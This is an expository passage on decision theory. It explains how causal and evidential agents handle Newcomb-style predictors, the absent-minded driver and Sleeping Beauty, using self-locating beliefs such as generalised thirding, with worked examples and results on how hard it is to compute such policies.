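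### Refusing the boxes without randomising

An agent can refuse the Adversarial Offer and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if it does not commit to a single probability distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a buyer who considers several distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. He evaluates each option by the distribution that is worst for it. If the worst distribution for each box gives it a 25% chance of being full, each purchase is worth −$0.25 and he refuses both. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $1,000 under every distribution, so he still takes both boxes. However, he also turns down two bets that cannot both fail, since at least one box in the Adversarial Offer is always full. An agent that maximises expected utility under a single distribution would have to accept one of them at these prices.

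EDT also avoids the offer, but *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a way to take money from evidential agents. A homeowner hears a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He sends it only if the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying is excellent evidence that the house is sound, so EDT recommends paying, even though the payment has no effect on the termites. A homeowner who would pay receives the letter only when her house is sound, so she loses $1,000 each time and gains nothing.

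## When the agent may be one of several copies

A predictor can forecast a program's choice by running a copy of the program in the same situation. If the copy cannot tell that it is a copy, the original cannot be sure that it is the original. This uncertainty matters to CDT because an action's effects depend on which of the two is acting. Cooper and colleagues record that Scott Aaronson (2005), Radford Neal (2006) and Jessica Taylor (2016) all argued along these lines that a causal agent might take one box in Newcomb's problem.

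Suppose the predictor runs one simulation of the agent and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the original. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the box, which is worth $1,000,000 to the original whatever the original does later. If it is the original, the contents of the box are already fixed and taking one box costs $1,000. The expected gain from one-boxing is

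0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

Even a small credence in being the simulation is enough to make taking one box the better choice. The two options break even at a credence of 1/1,001, so an agent should take both boxes only if it is more than 99.9% sure that it is the original.

The argument doesn't require any influence on the past. The agent affects either the prediction or its own act, depending on which copy it is. Cooper and colleagues contrast this with theories such as functional decision theory, in which one decision affects both. Nozick's baseball player is in a different position because nothing runs a copy of him to see which career he picks. He therefore has no reason to think that his choice might settle who his father was.

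The argument assumes that the simulation cares about money the original will receive. A simulation that cared only about its own winnings would have no reason to get the box filled for the original. The models Cooper and colleagues use include this assumption, because they assign a single utility to the whole outcome and every copy tries to maximise it.

### Halving and thirding

The predictor that is right 75% of the time can also work by simulation. It tosses a fair coin. On heads it fills the opaque box with probability 1/2. On tails it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer finds it with probability 0.25.

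The agent has to judge how likely it is to be the simulation. This is a form of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. The problem is how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. Halvers answer 1/2, because she knew she would wake at least once in either case and has learned nothing new. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of her awakenings would follow heads.

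In the Newcomb case, the agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails. Both views divide the credence in tails equally between the two copies.

| Which copy the agent is | Halving | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| The original, after heads | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| The original, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The simulation, after tails | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Under halving, one-boxing has an expected gain over two-boxing of 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250. Under thirding, the gain is 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667, so a causal agent takes one box on either view.

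Thirders and halvers choose differently only when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose it simulates the agent with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random, so its accuracy is (1 + t)/2. A thirder's credence in being the simulation is t/(1 + t), and a halver's is t/2. Thirders take one box when t is above 0.001, or accuracy is above 50.05%, which is the threshold that Gardner's readers found. Halvers take one box only when accuracy is above about 50.1%, so they choose the worse policy when it is between the two thresholds.

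### Compatibility with self-locating beliefs

Generalised Thirding (GT) extends the thirder's rule to any number of decision points. Let n(s) be the expected number of times that decision point s occurs when the agent has policy π, and let N be the sum of these numbers over all decision points. The agent's credence that it is now at s is n(s)/N. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) introduced the rule under the name "consistency". Others call it the self-indication assumption.

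Cooper and colleagues define compatibility for any theory of self-locating beliefs, X. Such a theory takes a decision problem and a policy and gives a probability for each decision point, and it may not use the utilities in the problem. The causal value of an action is then an average over the places where the agent might be:

q_X(a;π) = Σ P_X(s | π) × (expected utility of taking a at s and following π everywhere else), summed over s.

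A policy π is a CDT+X policy if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest q_X. This adds an average over decision points to the earlier definition of compatibility. An agent that is certain of being the original is a special case.

The choice of X can reverse which action is recommended. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box may hold 10 and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor runs one simulation of the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes one box. As before, an agent that is certain of being the original always takes both boxes. Under GT, the agent has credence 1/2 that it is the original and 1/2 that it is the simulation. One-boxing is then better by 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 at every p, so the only CDT+GT policy is always to take one box.

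### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein studied problems of imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets something it once knew. Their main example contains no predictor. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. He therefore has to use the same policy at both. If c is the probability that he continues, then

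V = 4c(1 − c) + c² = 4c − 3c².

The driver's expected payoff is highest, at 4/3, when he continues with probability c = 2/3. Always continuing earns 1 and always exiting earns 0, so he gains from randomising even though nobody is trying to predict him.

The example became known as a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan on the road. Suppose he cannot randomise and has decided to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting then seems to have an expected payoff of 2, compared with 1 for continuing. Yet his preferences have not changed, and he has learned nothing since he left the bar, because he already knew he would reach an exit.

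Randomising does not remove the problem. With c = 2/3, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so under GT his credences are 3/5 and 2/5. Suppose he now considers a new value of c for this exit and any later one. Its expected value is

3/5 × (4c − 3c²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3c),

which is highest at c = 1/3. Switching to 1/3 looks worth 1.8, while his original plan looks worth 1.6. But a driver who always switches earns only 1 on average. His calculation counts the effect of the change at the second exit twice, once when he imagines being at the first exit and planning ahead, and again when he imagines being at the second.

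The conflict disappears if he varies only his present action and assumes that he follows π at the other exit.

- Exiting is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.
- Continuing from the first exit brings him to the second, where his policy earns 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. Continuing from the second earns 1. The average is 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

Exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so the driver has no causal reason to depart from the best policy. This is also the only CDT+GT policy, because continuing would be better if c were lower and exiting would be better if it were higher.

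Piccione and Rubinstein called this the modified multiselves approach. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry held that it was the only correct one, because a driver at one exit cannot control what happens at an exit where he isn't. Itzhak Gilboa modelled the driver as two independent agents, each equally likely to act first. But this game also has an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. It earns 2 on average, and a single driver cannot achieve it because he cannot tell which agent he is supposed to be.

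Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied to these critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, accepting that the approach was plausible but not that it was compulsory. The critics had called control over later exits a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein answered that it is just as mysterious why a driver should treat a change of action as a one-off that is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. This is the same dispute as the one between CDT and EDT, with the driver's later self in place of the predictor.

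### Why the best policy is always compatible

The agreement at c = 2/3 is an instance of a general result. When every responding part of the environment is an exact copy of the agent,

N × (causal gain from action a) = slope of V in the direction of a.

The causal gain is the GT value of taking a now minus the GT value of acting on π now. The slope is the rate at which V changes as the policy shifts towards a. The proof is based on what happens when the agent makes a small shift.

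1. At each decision point, the agent acts on π with probability 1 − ε and takes a with probability ε, independently each time. This is the shifted policy.
2. The expected number of replacements at point s is about ε × n(s). Two or more replacements in the same run have a probability of order ε², which becomes negligible compared with ε as ε shrinks.
3. A single replacement at s changes the expected utility by G(s,a), the value of taking a there minus the value of acting on π there, when the agent follows π at all other points.
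4. V therefore changes by about ε × Σ n(s) G(s,a). Dividing by ε gives the slope, Σ n(s) G(s,a).
5. The GT credence in s is n(s)/N, so the causal gain is Σ (n(s)/N) G(s,a), which is the slope divided by N.

The 75% predictor can be used to check these gains. The expected number of decision points is 1.5, and multiplying this by a gain of $332,667 gives $499,000, which is the difference between a one-boxer's average of $750,000 and a two-boxer's $251,000. Multiplying it by the halver's gain of $249,250 would give only about $374,000.

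The result also restores the part of the slope that CDT left out in Newcomb's problem with prizes of 10 and 5, which is the gain of 10 from the predictor's response. If that response comes from a simulation of the agent, the agent may be the simulation, in which case its action causes the gain, so CDT includes it too.

Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that every ex ante optimal policy is compatible. At such a policy, V cannot slope upwards in any direction, so no action has a positive causal gain. In a 2022 working paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer used the same reasoning to show that π is a CDT+GT policy exactly when the slope of V is zero or negative in the direction of every action.

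### Compatible policies that are not optimal

The slope condition also holds at policies that are far from the best. Taylor's 2016 post, *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, shows that being a CDT+SIA policy is necessary but not sufficient for being the best policy. UDT is updateless decision theory, which selects the policy that is best ex ante, and SIA is the self-indication assumption.

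*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) includes a longer highway on which the driver gets 6 if he continues twice and then exits, and nothing otherwise. Now V = 6c²(1 − c), which peaks at about 0.89 when c = 2/3. Always exiting earns 0, the lowest possible value, but it is also a CDT+GT policy. A driver with this policy knows that he is at the first exit and that he would leave at the second, so continuing once gains him nothing. To do better, he would have to change his action at several exits, but under CDT he considers changing only one at a time.

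An offer to stop driving creates a similar problem on the original highway. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern noticed in 1997 that the driver values his journey at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 when he reaches an exit, so on the road he would refuse a payment of 4/3 to quit. Suppose he is offered 1.5 at every exit. He should accept at the first exit, where his plan is worth 4/3, but refuse at the second, where it is worth 2. He doesn't know which exit he is at, and accepting once has an expected gain of 3/5 × 1/6 − 2/5 × 1/2 = −0.1. Always refusing the offer and continuing with probability 2/3 is therefore a CDT+GT policy. Its expected payoff is 4/3, although always accepting would earn 1.5.

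With a second player, a compatible policy can even be the worst available response. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) describes an absent-minded driver who is running from a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and a camera ensures she is caught if she takes the second exit. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 otherwise. If he waits at the first exit with probability r and she continues at each exit with probability c, her expected payoff is rc² + (1 − r)(1 − c). For any r above 0 this is convex in c, so mixing is never better for her than the better of the two deterministic policies. But he can catch her if she uses a deterministic policy, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in which she randomises independently at each exit.

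Lambert and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists if each player evaluates only the present action. At equilibrium in this game, the driver continues with probability about 0.62, the policeman waits at the first exit with probability about 0.45, and the driver escapes about 38% of the time. Against the same policeman, always taking the first exit would succeed about 55% of the time. Her probability of continuing minimizes her chance of escape against this policeman. The slope is zero at that minimum, so changing a single action does not help her.

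### Evidential agents and halving

An evidential agent, by contrast, takes its present choice as evidence of what it does at every other point where it has the same information. Whether halving or thirding serves an agent well therefore depends on which decision theory it uses. For example, suppose that at each awakening Beauty can take a bet that wins her a prize if the coin landed heads and loses her $1 if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she wins the prize once on heads and loses $1 twice on tails, so accepting is the better policy when the prize is above $2. The table gives the prize above which each kind of agent accepts.

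| | Halving | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1 | $2 |
| EDT | $2 | $4 |

A causal agent counts only the bet it is considering, so it needs the thirder's credence to give enough weight to the second loss. An evidential agent already counts both losses on tails. If it is also a thirder, it counts them twice and refuses bets that it should accept. Piccione and Rubinstein argued against halving using a bet with this structure and a prize of $1.10. A causal halver expects to gain $0.05 each time it accepts, but always accepting loses $0.45 on average.

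Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), pair EDT with a rule called generalised double halving. The agent considers every complete course of events that includes at least one decision point like its present one. It gives each the probability it had at the outset, rescaled so that the total is 1. How often the agent has to decide within a course of events makes no difference. Under this rule the driver always reaches an exit, so he learns nothing by reaching one. The value he assigns to continuing with probability c is simply V, and he chooses 2/3 without any paradox. (The halving is "double" because Beauty stays at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday.)

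If all the decision points look alike, the policies that satisfy EDT with double halving are exactly the ex ante optimal ones, so always exiting on the longer highway is ruled out. If the agent can tell some points apart, EDT with double halving can also permit a policy that is not ex ante optimal. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the example of an agent that chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. The agent gets 2 for going right twice, 1 for going left twice and nothing for a mixture. An agent that always goes left would do worse if it changed either choice alone, so both EDT and CDT permit that policy. As Tewolde and colleagues note, every ex ante optimal policy satisfies EDT with double halving, and every policy that satisfies EDT with double halving is a CDT+GT policy, but neither converse holds.

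### How hard these policies are to find

V is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, and Tewolde and colleagues show that any such polynomial can arise from a problem of imperfect recall. Maximising polynomials is hard in general. Deciding whether some policy reaches a given ex ante value is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and most computer scientists believe none can. The problem remains NP-hard even if all the decision points look alike and no run has more than three moves.

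CDT+GT policies are easier to find because they only have to satisfy a condition on slopes. Tewolde and colleagues prove that they are exactly the points that meet the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order test for a maximum under constraints. An agent can therefore look for one by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving its policy in a direction that increases V. Computing one to very high precision can still take a long time. The problem is complete for the complexity class CLS, at least when it is easy to compute a lower bound on how often the agent reaches any decision situation that it reaches at all. CLS contains problems that can be solved by gradually improving a continuous function, though perhaps only after a huge number of steps. *Imperfect-Recall Games* reports an efficient algorithm for moderate precision.

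Finding a policy that satisfies EDT with double halving is harder. If the number of actions is unlimited, no efficient algorithm can find one to even moderate precision, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory. If the number of actions is fixed, moderate precision is feasible, and finding a policy to high precision is complete for PLS, a class thought to be larger than CLS. Checking a proposed policy is also easier for a causal agent, which only has to compare the available actions one by one. An evidential agent has to compare every mixture of them, which again means maximising a polynomial.

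*Imperfect-Recall Games* raises the question of whether these results make CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. They do only if the agent can accept whichever compatible policy it finds. Determining whether any CDT+GT policy reaches a given value is again NP-hard, so CDT makes the problem easier by permitting policies as poor as always exiting.

### Choosing beliefs for their payoffs

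Much of the debate about Sleeping Beauty has relied on bets like the one above. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, Conitzer describes the method: one constructs a decision problem around the puzzle, works out what each candidate belief would lead Beauty to do, and asks whether the result is reasonable. One may object that a probability should reflect evidence, and that the profit from holding a belief is no evidence that the belief is true. The table of bets strengthens this objection. A causal thirder and an evidential halver accept exactly the same bets, so their success cannot show which has the right credence. Betting results can only count against particular pairings of belief and decision theory.

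Defenders of GT can reply that the rule does not refer to payoffs. Cooper and colleagues' definition excludes any theory of belief that depends on the utilities. Piccione and Rubinstein based the rule on frequencies, because if the driver made the same journey every night, three-fifths of the exits he came to would be first exits. Defenders can therefore argue that the rule has support independent of the theorem that its credences lead a causal agent to accept the best policy. However, Piccione and Rubinstein were unsure which rule was right, since the halver's rule also seemed reasonable to them.

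They also considered not calculating expected utility at an exit at all. Leonard Savage's theory of choice requires that the state of the world not depend on the act, but whether the driver is now at the second exit depends on what he did at the first, where he was following the same policy. GT deals with this by computing the credences from π and holding them fixed while the driver compares actions, as CDT does with a prediction. If π is not compatible, the driver will depart from it, and the credences he used will then be wrong.

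### Predictors that do not run a copy

A predictor can work without simulating anyone, for example by using the agent's DNA, statistics about similar people, or a mathematical proof about the agent's code. None of these methods obviously involves a second agent facing the two boxes.

The simulation argument may still hold if the agent is merely unsure how the predictor works. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor runs one faithful simulation, and that otherwise the contents of the box do not depend on the agent's choice. By the thirder's rule, its credence in being the simulation is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099. In expectation, one-boxing then gains about $9,900 from the case where the agent is the simulation and loses about $990 from the case where it is not.

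An agent that is certain there is no simulation needs a different reason to one-box. Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent should identify with something may depend only on how that thing behaves. If a prediction will always match the agent's action, perhaps the agent should treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself, even if the predictor never ran the agent's program. This removes the distinction between a copy that has the agent's experiences and a process that merely produces the same output. A two-boxer can reply that the agent sees the boxes, so it already knows it is not a table of statistics.

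The suggestion is also clearest when the prediction matches the action exactly. A predictor might instead respond to the agent's probabilities according to some curve, with no particular action that corresponds to the agent's own. The agent then has to work out how many copies of itself this response amounts to, and what each copy does, before it can apply GT.

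## Extending the result to predictors that are not copies

When every responding part of the environment is an exact copy of the agent, the ex ante optimal policy is always a CDT+GT policy. Most predictors are not copies, and they may respond only weakly to the agent's policy, or hardly at all until some action becomes more likely than not. For every predictor whose response changes smoothly with the policy, Cooper and colleagues found self-locating beliefs under which CDT permits the ex ante optimal policy. They also proved that no reasonable beliefs always work when the response can jump.

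### Dependants and dependence functions

In their model, a decision problem passes through a series of states until it reaches a terminal state, which determines the agent's utility. Somebody acts in each of the earlier states. Cooper and colleagues call the parties that act "dependants", because their behaviour depends on the agent's policy. A dependant can be a predictor, a twin or the agent itself. A problem consists of

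- a set of states, some of them terminal, with probabilities for where the problem starts;
- a rule that says which dependant acts in each non-terminal state;
- a finite set of actions;
- a transition rule, which gives the probabilities of the next state after each action;
- a utility for each terminal state;
- a dependence function Fⱼ for each dependant j, which maps the agent's policy π to that dependant's policy.

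Once π is settled, dependant j follows the policy Fⱼ(π), drawing independently from it each time it acts. V(π) is the expected utility of the resulting terminal state. The agent and any exact copy of it are dependants whose function is the identity, F(π) = π.

The function F describes what the agent expects others to do, given its own policy. It may reflect a simulation, a family resemblance or a reading of the agent's genes, and the model treats all three the same way.

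### A twin who must cooperate twice

The running example is a prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming memories, and wakes twice to make the decision. If she defects on either awakening, her testimony counts against Dorothea. Dorothea's utilities are

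| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating costs Dorothea 2 in either column, and having Theodora cooperate twice is worth 3 in either row. Let p be Dorothea's probability of cooperating and F(p) the probability that Theodora cooperates on any one awakening. Theodora's two draws are independent, so

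V(p) = 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)².

The twins reason alike, but in the first version of the story Theodora is the more indecisive of the two. Her dependence function is

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³,

an S-shaped curve that rises from 1/6 at p = 0 to 5/6 at p = 1. Always defecting and always cooperating both earn Dorothea about 2.08. The best policy is to cooperate with probability of about 0.88, which earns 2.19. The curve flattens near p = 1, so the last bit of cooperation costs Dorothea as much as the rest but brings almost no response from her sister.

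If Dorothea is certain that she is Dorothea and holds Theodora's behaviour fixed, then according to CDT she should defect. GT does not directly help, because Theodora is not a copy of her.

### An exact model built from simulations

Theodora's dependence function can be interpreted as the result of simulating Dorothea's decision. Suppose that on each awakening Theodora runs three independent simulations, then takes the more frequent action with probability 5/6 and the other with probability 1/6. At least two of the three simulations result in cooperation with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora cooperates with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which is F(p).

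In this model everything that responds to Dorothea is a copy of her, so she can apply GT. There are six simulations, three on each of two awakenings, and one real Dorothea, so her credence is 1/7 that she is the real one and 6/7 that she is a simulation.

If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is a simulation, her action changes the majority only when the other two simulations disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). A changed majority raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that awakening by 2/3. This benefits Dorothea only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening, which has probability F(p), and the benefit is then 3. Altogether the simulation gains 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) × 3 = 4p(1 − p)F(p) by cooperating. The causal gain from cooperating instead of defecting is therefore

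(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

Multiplying this by 7, the number of copies, gives 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2, which is exactly dV/dp.

| p | Causal gain from cooperating | V | Compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2/7 | 2.08 | Yes |
| 0.36 | 0 | 1.68 | Yes |
| 0.88 | 0 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | −2/7 | 2.08 | No |

Always defecting is compatible because one simulation cannot change the majority by cooperating when the other two are certain to defect. Always cooperating is not compatible, since one defection among the three simulations would not change the majority either, and the real Dorothea would save 2 by defecting. At p = 0.36 Dorothea is indifferent between the two actions, even though this is her worst policy. The only optimal policy is p = 0.88.

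The number of simulations in the model is partly arbitrary. Theodora could run a fourth simulation on each awakening and ignore it. Dorothea's credence that she is real would then fall from 1/7 to 1/9, and her causal gain would shrink but keep its sign. Cooper and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Whichever exact model the agent uses, its compatible policies are those from which no small shift towards any action raises V.

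An exact model exists when F is a polynomial in the action probabilities that one can write without negative coefficients. Theodora's function contains the term −(4/3)p³, but it is also equal to

(5/6)p³ + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (1/6)(1 − p)³.

Each product of p and 1 − p is the probability of drawing a particular sequence of actions. The coefficients come from counting these sequences, with each weighted by Theodora's probability of cooperating after it, so none can be negative.

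Some polynomials fail this test. Suppose a predictor fills a box with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of taking some action. At p = 0 it never fills the box, so it must leave the box empty whenever none of its simulations takes the action. At p = 1/2 it always fills the box, but any finite number of simulations might all avoid the action by chance, and the predictor would then have to leave the box empty. No finite number of simulations can therefore reproduce both responses. When the agent has two actions, a polynomial predictor has an exact model exactly when its probability of filling the box is constant or stays strictly between 0 and 1 for all 0 < p < 1.

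### Approximating a response that is not a polynomial

In the second version, Dorothea is also on medication. With probability 0.2 it confuses her and she chooses at random, and otherwise it has no effect. If her policy is to cooperate with probability p, she actually cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. She expects Theodora to cooperate on both awakenings with this same overall probability, so on each awakening

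F(p) = √(0.1 + 0.8p).

The ex ante value is 2(0.9 − 0.8p) + 3(0.1 + 0.8p) = 2.1 + 0.8p. Always cooperating is best and earns 2.9.

A square root is not a polynomial, so no exact model exists, but Theodora could approximate one by sampling. She would run N simulations on each awakening and apply F to the fraction that cooperate. If three out of four cooperated, for example, she would cooperate with probability F(0.75). As N grows, the fraction gets closer to p. Cooper and colleagues show that for any continuous F the error shrinks to zero uniformly across policies, and that the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the original.

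Suppose N is large and Dorothea is one of the simulations. Cooperating raises the fraction by 1/N, and so raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that awakening by about 0.4/(N√(0.1 + 0.8p)). The chance that Theodora cooperates on the other awakening is √(0.1 + 0.8p), so the square roots cancel and the chance of two cooperations rises by 0.4/N. If Dorothea is real, cooperating costs her 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, because her decision gets past the medication four times in five. There are 2N simulations and one real Dorothea, so the causal gain from cooperating is about

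(2N × 3 × 0.4/N − 1.6)/(2N + 1) = 0.8/(2N + 1).

This is positive, so for large N always cooperating is the only compatible policy. As N grows, Dorothea becomes almost certain that she is a simulation and that her action hardly matters. Her chance of being real shrinks at the same rate, so cooperating is still better.

This method depends on choosing sensible approximations. Adding tiny ripples to an approximation can keep it close to F, but each ripple creates new policies at which V is flat. By choosing where to put the ripples, Cooper and colleagues show that in a simple problem every policy is the limit of compatible policies for some sequence of approximations. The best policies are such limits for every sequence of approximations.

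### Matching the response near one policy

The CDT test of whether a policy is compatible depends only on what would happen if the agent acted differently once. This in turn depends on the value and slope of F at that policy, so a simulation model that matches both there is sufficient, even if it fits badly elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues call such a model a local approximation and prove that one exists exactly when F is differentiable.

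In the second version, the policy to test is p = 1, where F is √0.9, or about 0.95, and its slope is about 0.42. One simulation per awakening is enough. Theodora cooperates with probability 0.95 if the simulation cooperates and 0.53 if it defects. This replaces the curve with its tangent at p = 1, so it poorly describes how Theodora would treat a habitual defector, with whom she actually cooperates with probability of only 0.32 on each awakening.

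Dorothea now has credence 1/3 that she is the real Dorothea and 2/3 that she is one of the two simulations. By cooperating, she gains 3 × 0.95 × 0.42 = 1.2 if she is a simulation and loses 1.6 if she is real. The causal gain from cooperating is 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6, or about 0.27, so always cooperating is compatible.

A different policy would need a different tangent and perhaps more simulations. Dorothea must therefore believe that her policy is correlated with which simulations are being run, even though nothing she does now would change them. Cooper and colleagues compare this to ratifiability, which also requires the agent's beliefs and policy to be consistent with each other.

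### Generalised Generalised Thirding

The simulations are not essential. Cooper and colleagues read the credences directly from the slope of each dependence function, by a rule they call Generalised Generalised Thirding (GGT). It assigns each dependant j two things at every policy π:

- a weight ρⱼ, which is zero or positive and plays the part of a number of copies;
- a transformation function τⱼ, which turns each action a that the agent might take into a policy τⱼ(a) for the dependant.

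These must describe correctly what happens when the agent shifts its policy slightly towards a. If it keeps its old policy with weight 1 − ε and takes a with weight ε, the dependant's policy must become

Fⱼ(π) + ερⱼ[τⱼ(a) − Fⱼ(π)],

apart from an error that is negligible compared with ε. In other words, the dependant moves towards τⱼ(a) at ρⱼ times the rate at which the agent moves towards a. For an exact copy, one can take ρⱼ = 1 and τⱼ(a) = a. A dependant that does not respond to the agent can have a weight of zero.

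Under GT, the agent's credence that it is at state s is proportional to n(s), the expected number of times s occurs. Under GGT, this credence is proportional to ρⱼ n(s), where j is the dependant that acts at s. If the agent is at s and takes action a, dependant j acts according to τⱼ(a).

In the medicated version, Theodora can have a weight of 2 at every p. If she cooperates with probability F(p), the transformation functions give her probabilities of cooperating of

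(0.3 + 0.6p)/F(p) if Dorothea cooperates, and (0.1 + 0.6p)/F(p) if she defects.

A weight of 1 would be too small near p = 0, because the curve is so steep there that its tangent rises above 1 before p = 1, and a probability of cooperating cannot exceed 1. Doubling the weight halves the distance each action has to move Theodora.

The two awakenings contribute 2 × 2 = 4 to the total weight. The real Dorothea contributes 0.8, since the medication leaves her decision intact with probability 0.8 and her decision has no effect otherwise. Her credence that she is herself is 0.8/4.8 = 1/6, and her credence that she is at one of Theodora's awakenings is 5/6. (To obtain these credences, Cooper and colleagues give the medicated Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and leave her actions untransformed. That choice does not quite meet their own definition, but treating the confused and unconfused Dorothea as separate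 states does, and it leads to the same numbers.)

At one of Theodora's awakenings, cooperating raises Theodora's chance of cooperating by 0.2/F(p). She cooperates on the other awakening with probability F(p), so the chance of two cooperations rises by 0.2, which is worth 0.6. As herself, Dorothea loses 2. The causal gain from cooperating is

5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

This is positive at every p, so the only compatible policy is always to cooperate.

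Like the number of simulations, the weights are not unique. Any larger weight also works if the transformed actions move proportionally closer to F(π). Where a simulation model fits, GGT can use the model's number of simulations as the weight and give the same beliefs. The weight can also be smaller than any number of simulations that would work. For the function 16p⁴/(1 + 16p⁴) at p = 1/2, a weight of 2 is enough, but no model that runs two or fewer simulations on average has the right slope.

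### Why the best policy remains compatible

The proof for exact copies also works here with two changes. When the agent shifts its policy by ε towards a, the expected number of replaced actions at state s is about ερⱼ n(s) instead of ε n(s). The dependant also draws each replacement from τⱼ(a) instead of taking a.

Let G(s,a) be the change in expected utility when the dependant at s draws once from τⱼ(a) and everybody otherwise behaves as before. The slope of V in the direction of a is then Σ ρⱼ n(s) G(s,a), summed over the states. The GGT credences are the same numbers ρⱼ n(s), divided by their total W. Hence

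W × (causal gain from action a) = slope of V in the direction of a,

where the gain is relative to acting on π. As with exact copies, a policy is therefore compatible exactly when no small shift towards any action raises V, and every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition. If W is zero, nothing responds to the agent, the slope is zero and all actions are equally good.

For medicated Dorothea, the slope of V is 0.8, which is W (4.8) times the gain (1/6). It is the sum of −1.6 from her own action and 2.4 from Theodora's response. An agent certain of being Dorothea includes only the −1.6 in its causal calculation. Under GGT, she also has some credence that she is at a point where her action produces Theodora's response, which adds the 2.4.

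### Supplying an action or a whole policy

Both the simulation models and GGT assume that a simulated agent supplies a single action. This may seem unnatural if the predictor can read the agent's code and so work out the whole policy at once. A simulated agent could instead choose a policy, and the predictor could apply F to it. Cooper and colleagues reject this alternative because of a version of the Adversarial Offer, Oesterheld and Conitzer's problem in which a seller fills the boxes she predicts the buyer will not take.

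The buyer can again pay $1 for box 1 or box 2, or refuse. This time the predictor runs four simulations. If all four take the same box, it puts $3 in the other one. If all four refuse, it puts $3 in a box chosen at random. If they disagree, it leaves both boxes empty.

The best policy is to buy only about 4.6% of the time, choosing one box in 79% of purchases and the other in 21%. This earns about one cent on average. The buyer usually refuses in all four simulations, so a box is usually full when he does buy one.

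With single actions, this policy is compatible. The buyer has credence 1/5 that he is real and 4/5 that he is a simulation. If he is real, each box is full with probability about 0.41, and buying gains about $0.24. If he is a simulation, buying would break the agreement among the four simulations and probably leave both boxes empty, which costs the real buyer about $0.06 on average. One-fifth of the gain equals four-fifths of the loss, so he is indifferent.

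Now suppose that a simulated buyer supplies a whole policy, and that his present policy favours box 1. The best policy for him to supply is "always take box 2", because it would put $3 in box 1 for certain, and the real buyer takes box 1 more often. If he is real, box 2 is also the better purchase, because the predictor is slightly more likely to have filled it. So whatever credence he gives to being real, he wants to switch to always taking box 2. No policy that favours one box can be compatible under these beliefs, and this rules out both of the best policies, since each favours one box.

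A buyer who supplies a policy imagines changing all four simulations together, while one who supplies an action imagines changing only one. The slope of V measures the effect of changing one simulation at a time, so only beliefs about single actions match it.

### Predictors whose response jumps

No comparable result holds for discontinuous dependence functions. Cooper and colleagues state two conditions that a reasonable theory of self-locating beliefs should meet.

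- It should be *faithful*. If the problem contains an exact copy of the agent that exists with positive probability, the agent must have some credence in being that copy, and must think that choosing an action there makes the copy more likely to take it.
- It should not be *fanciful*. A fanciful theory gives positive credence to a state that cannot occur if the agent has the policy it believes it has.

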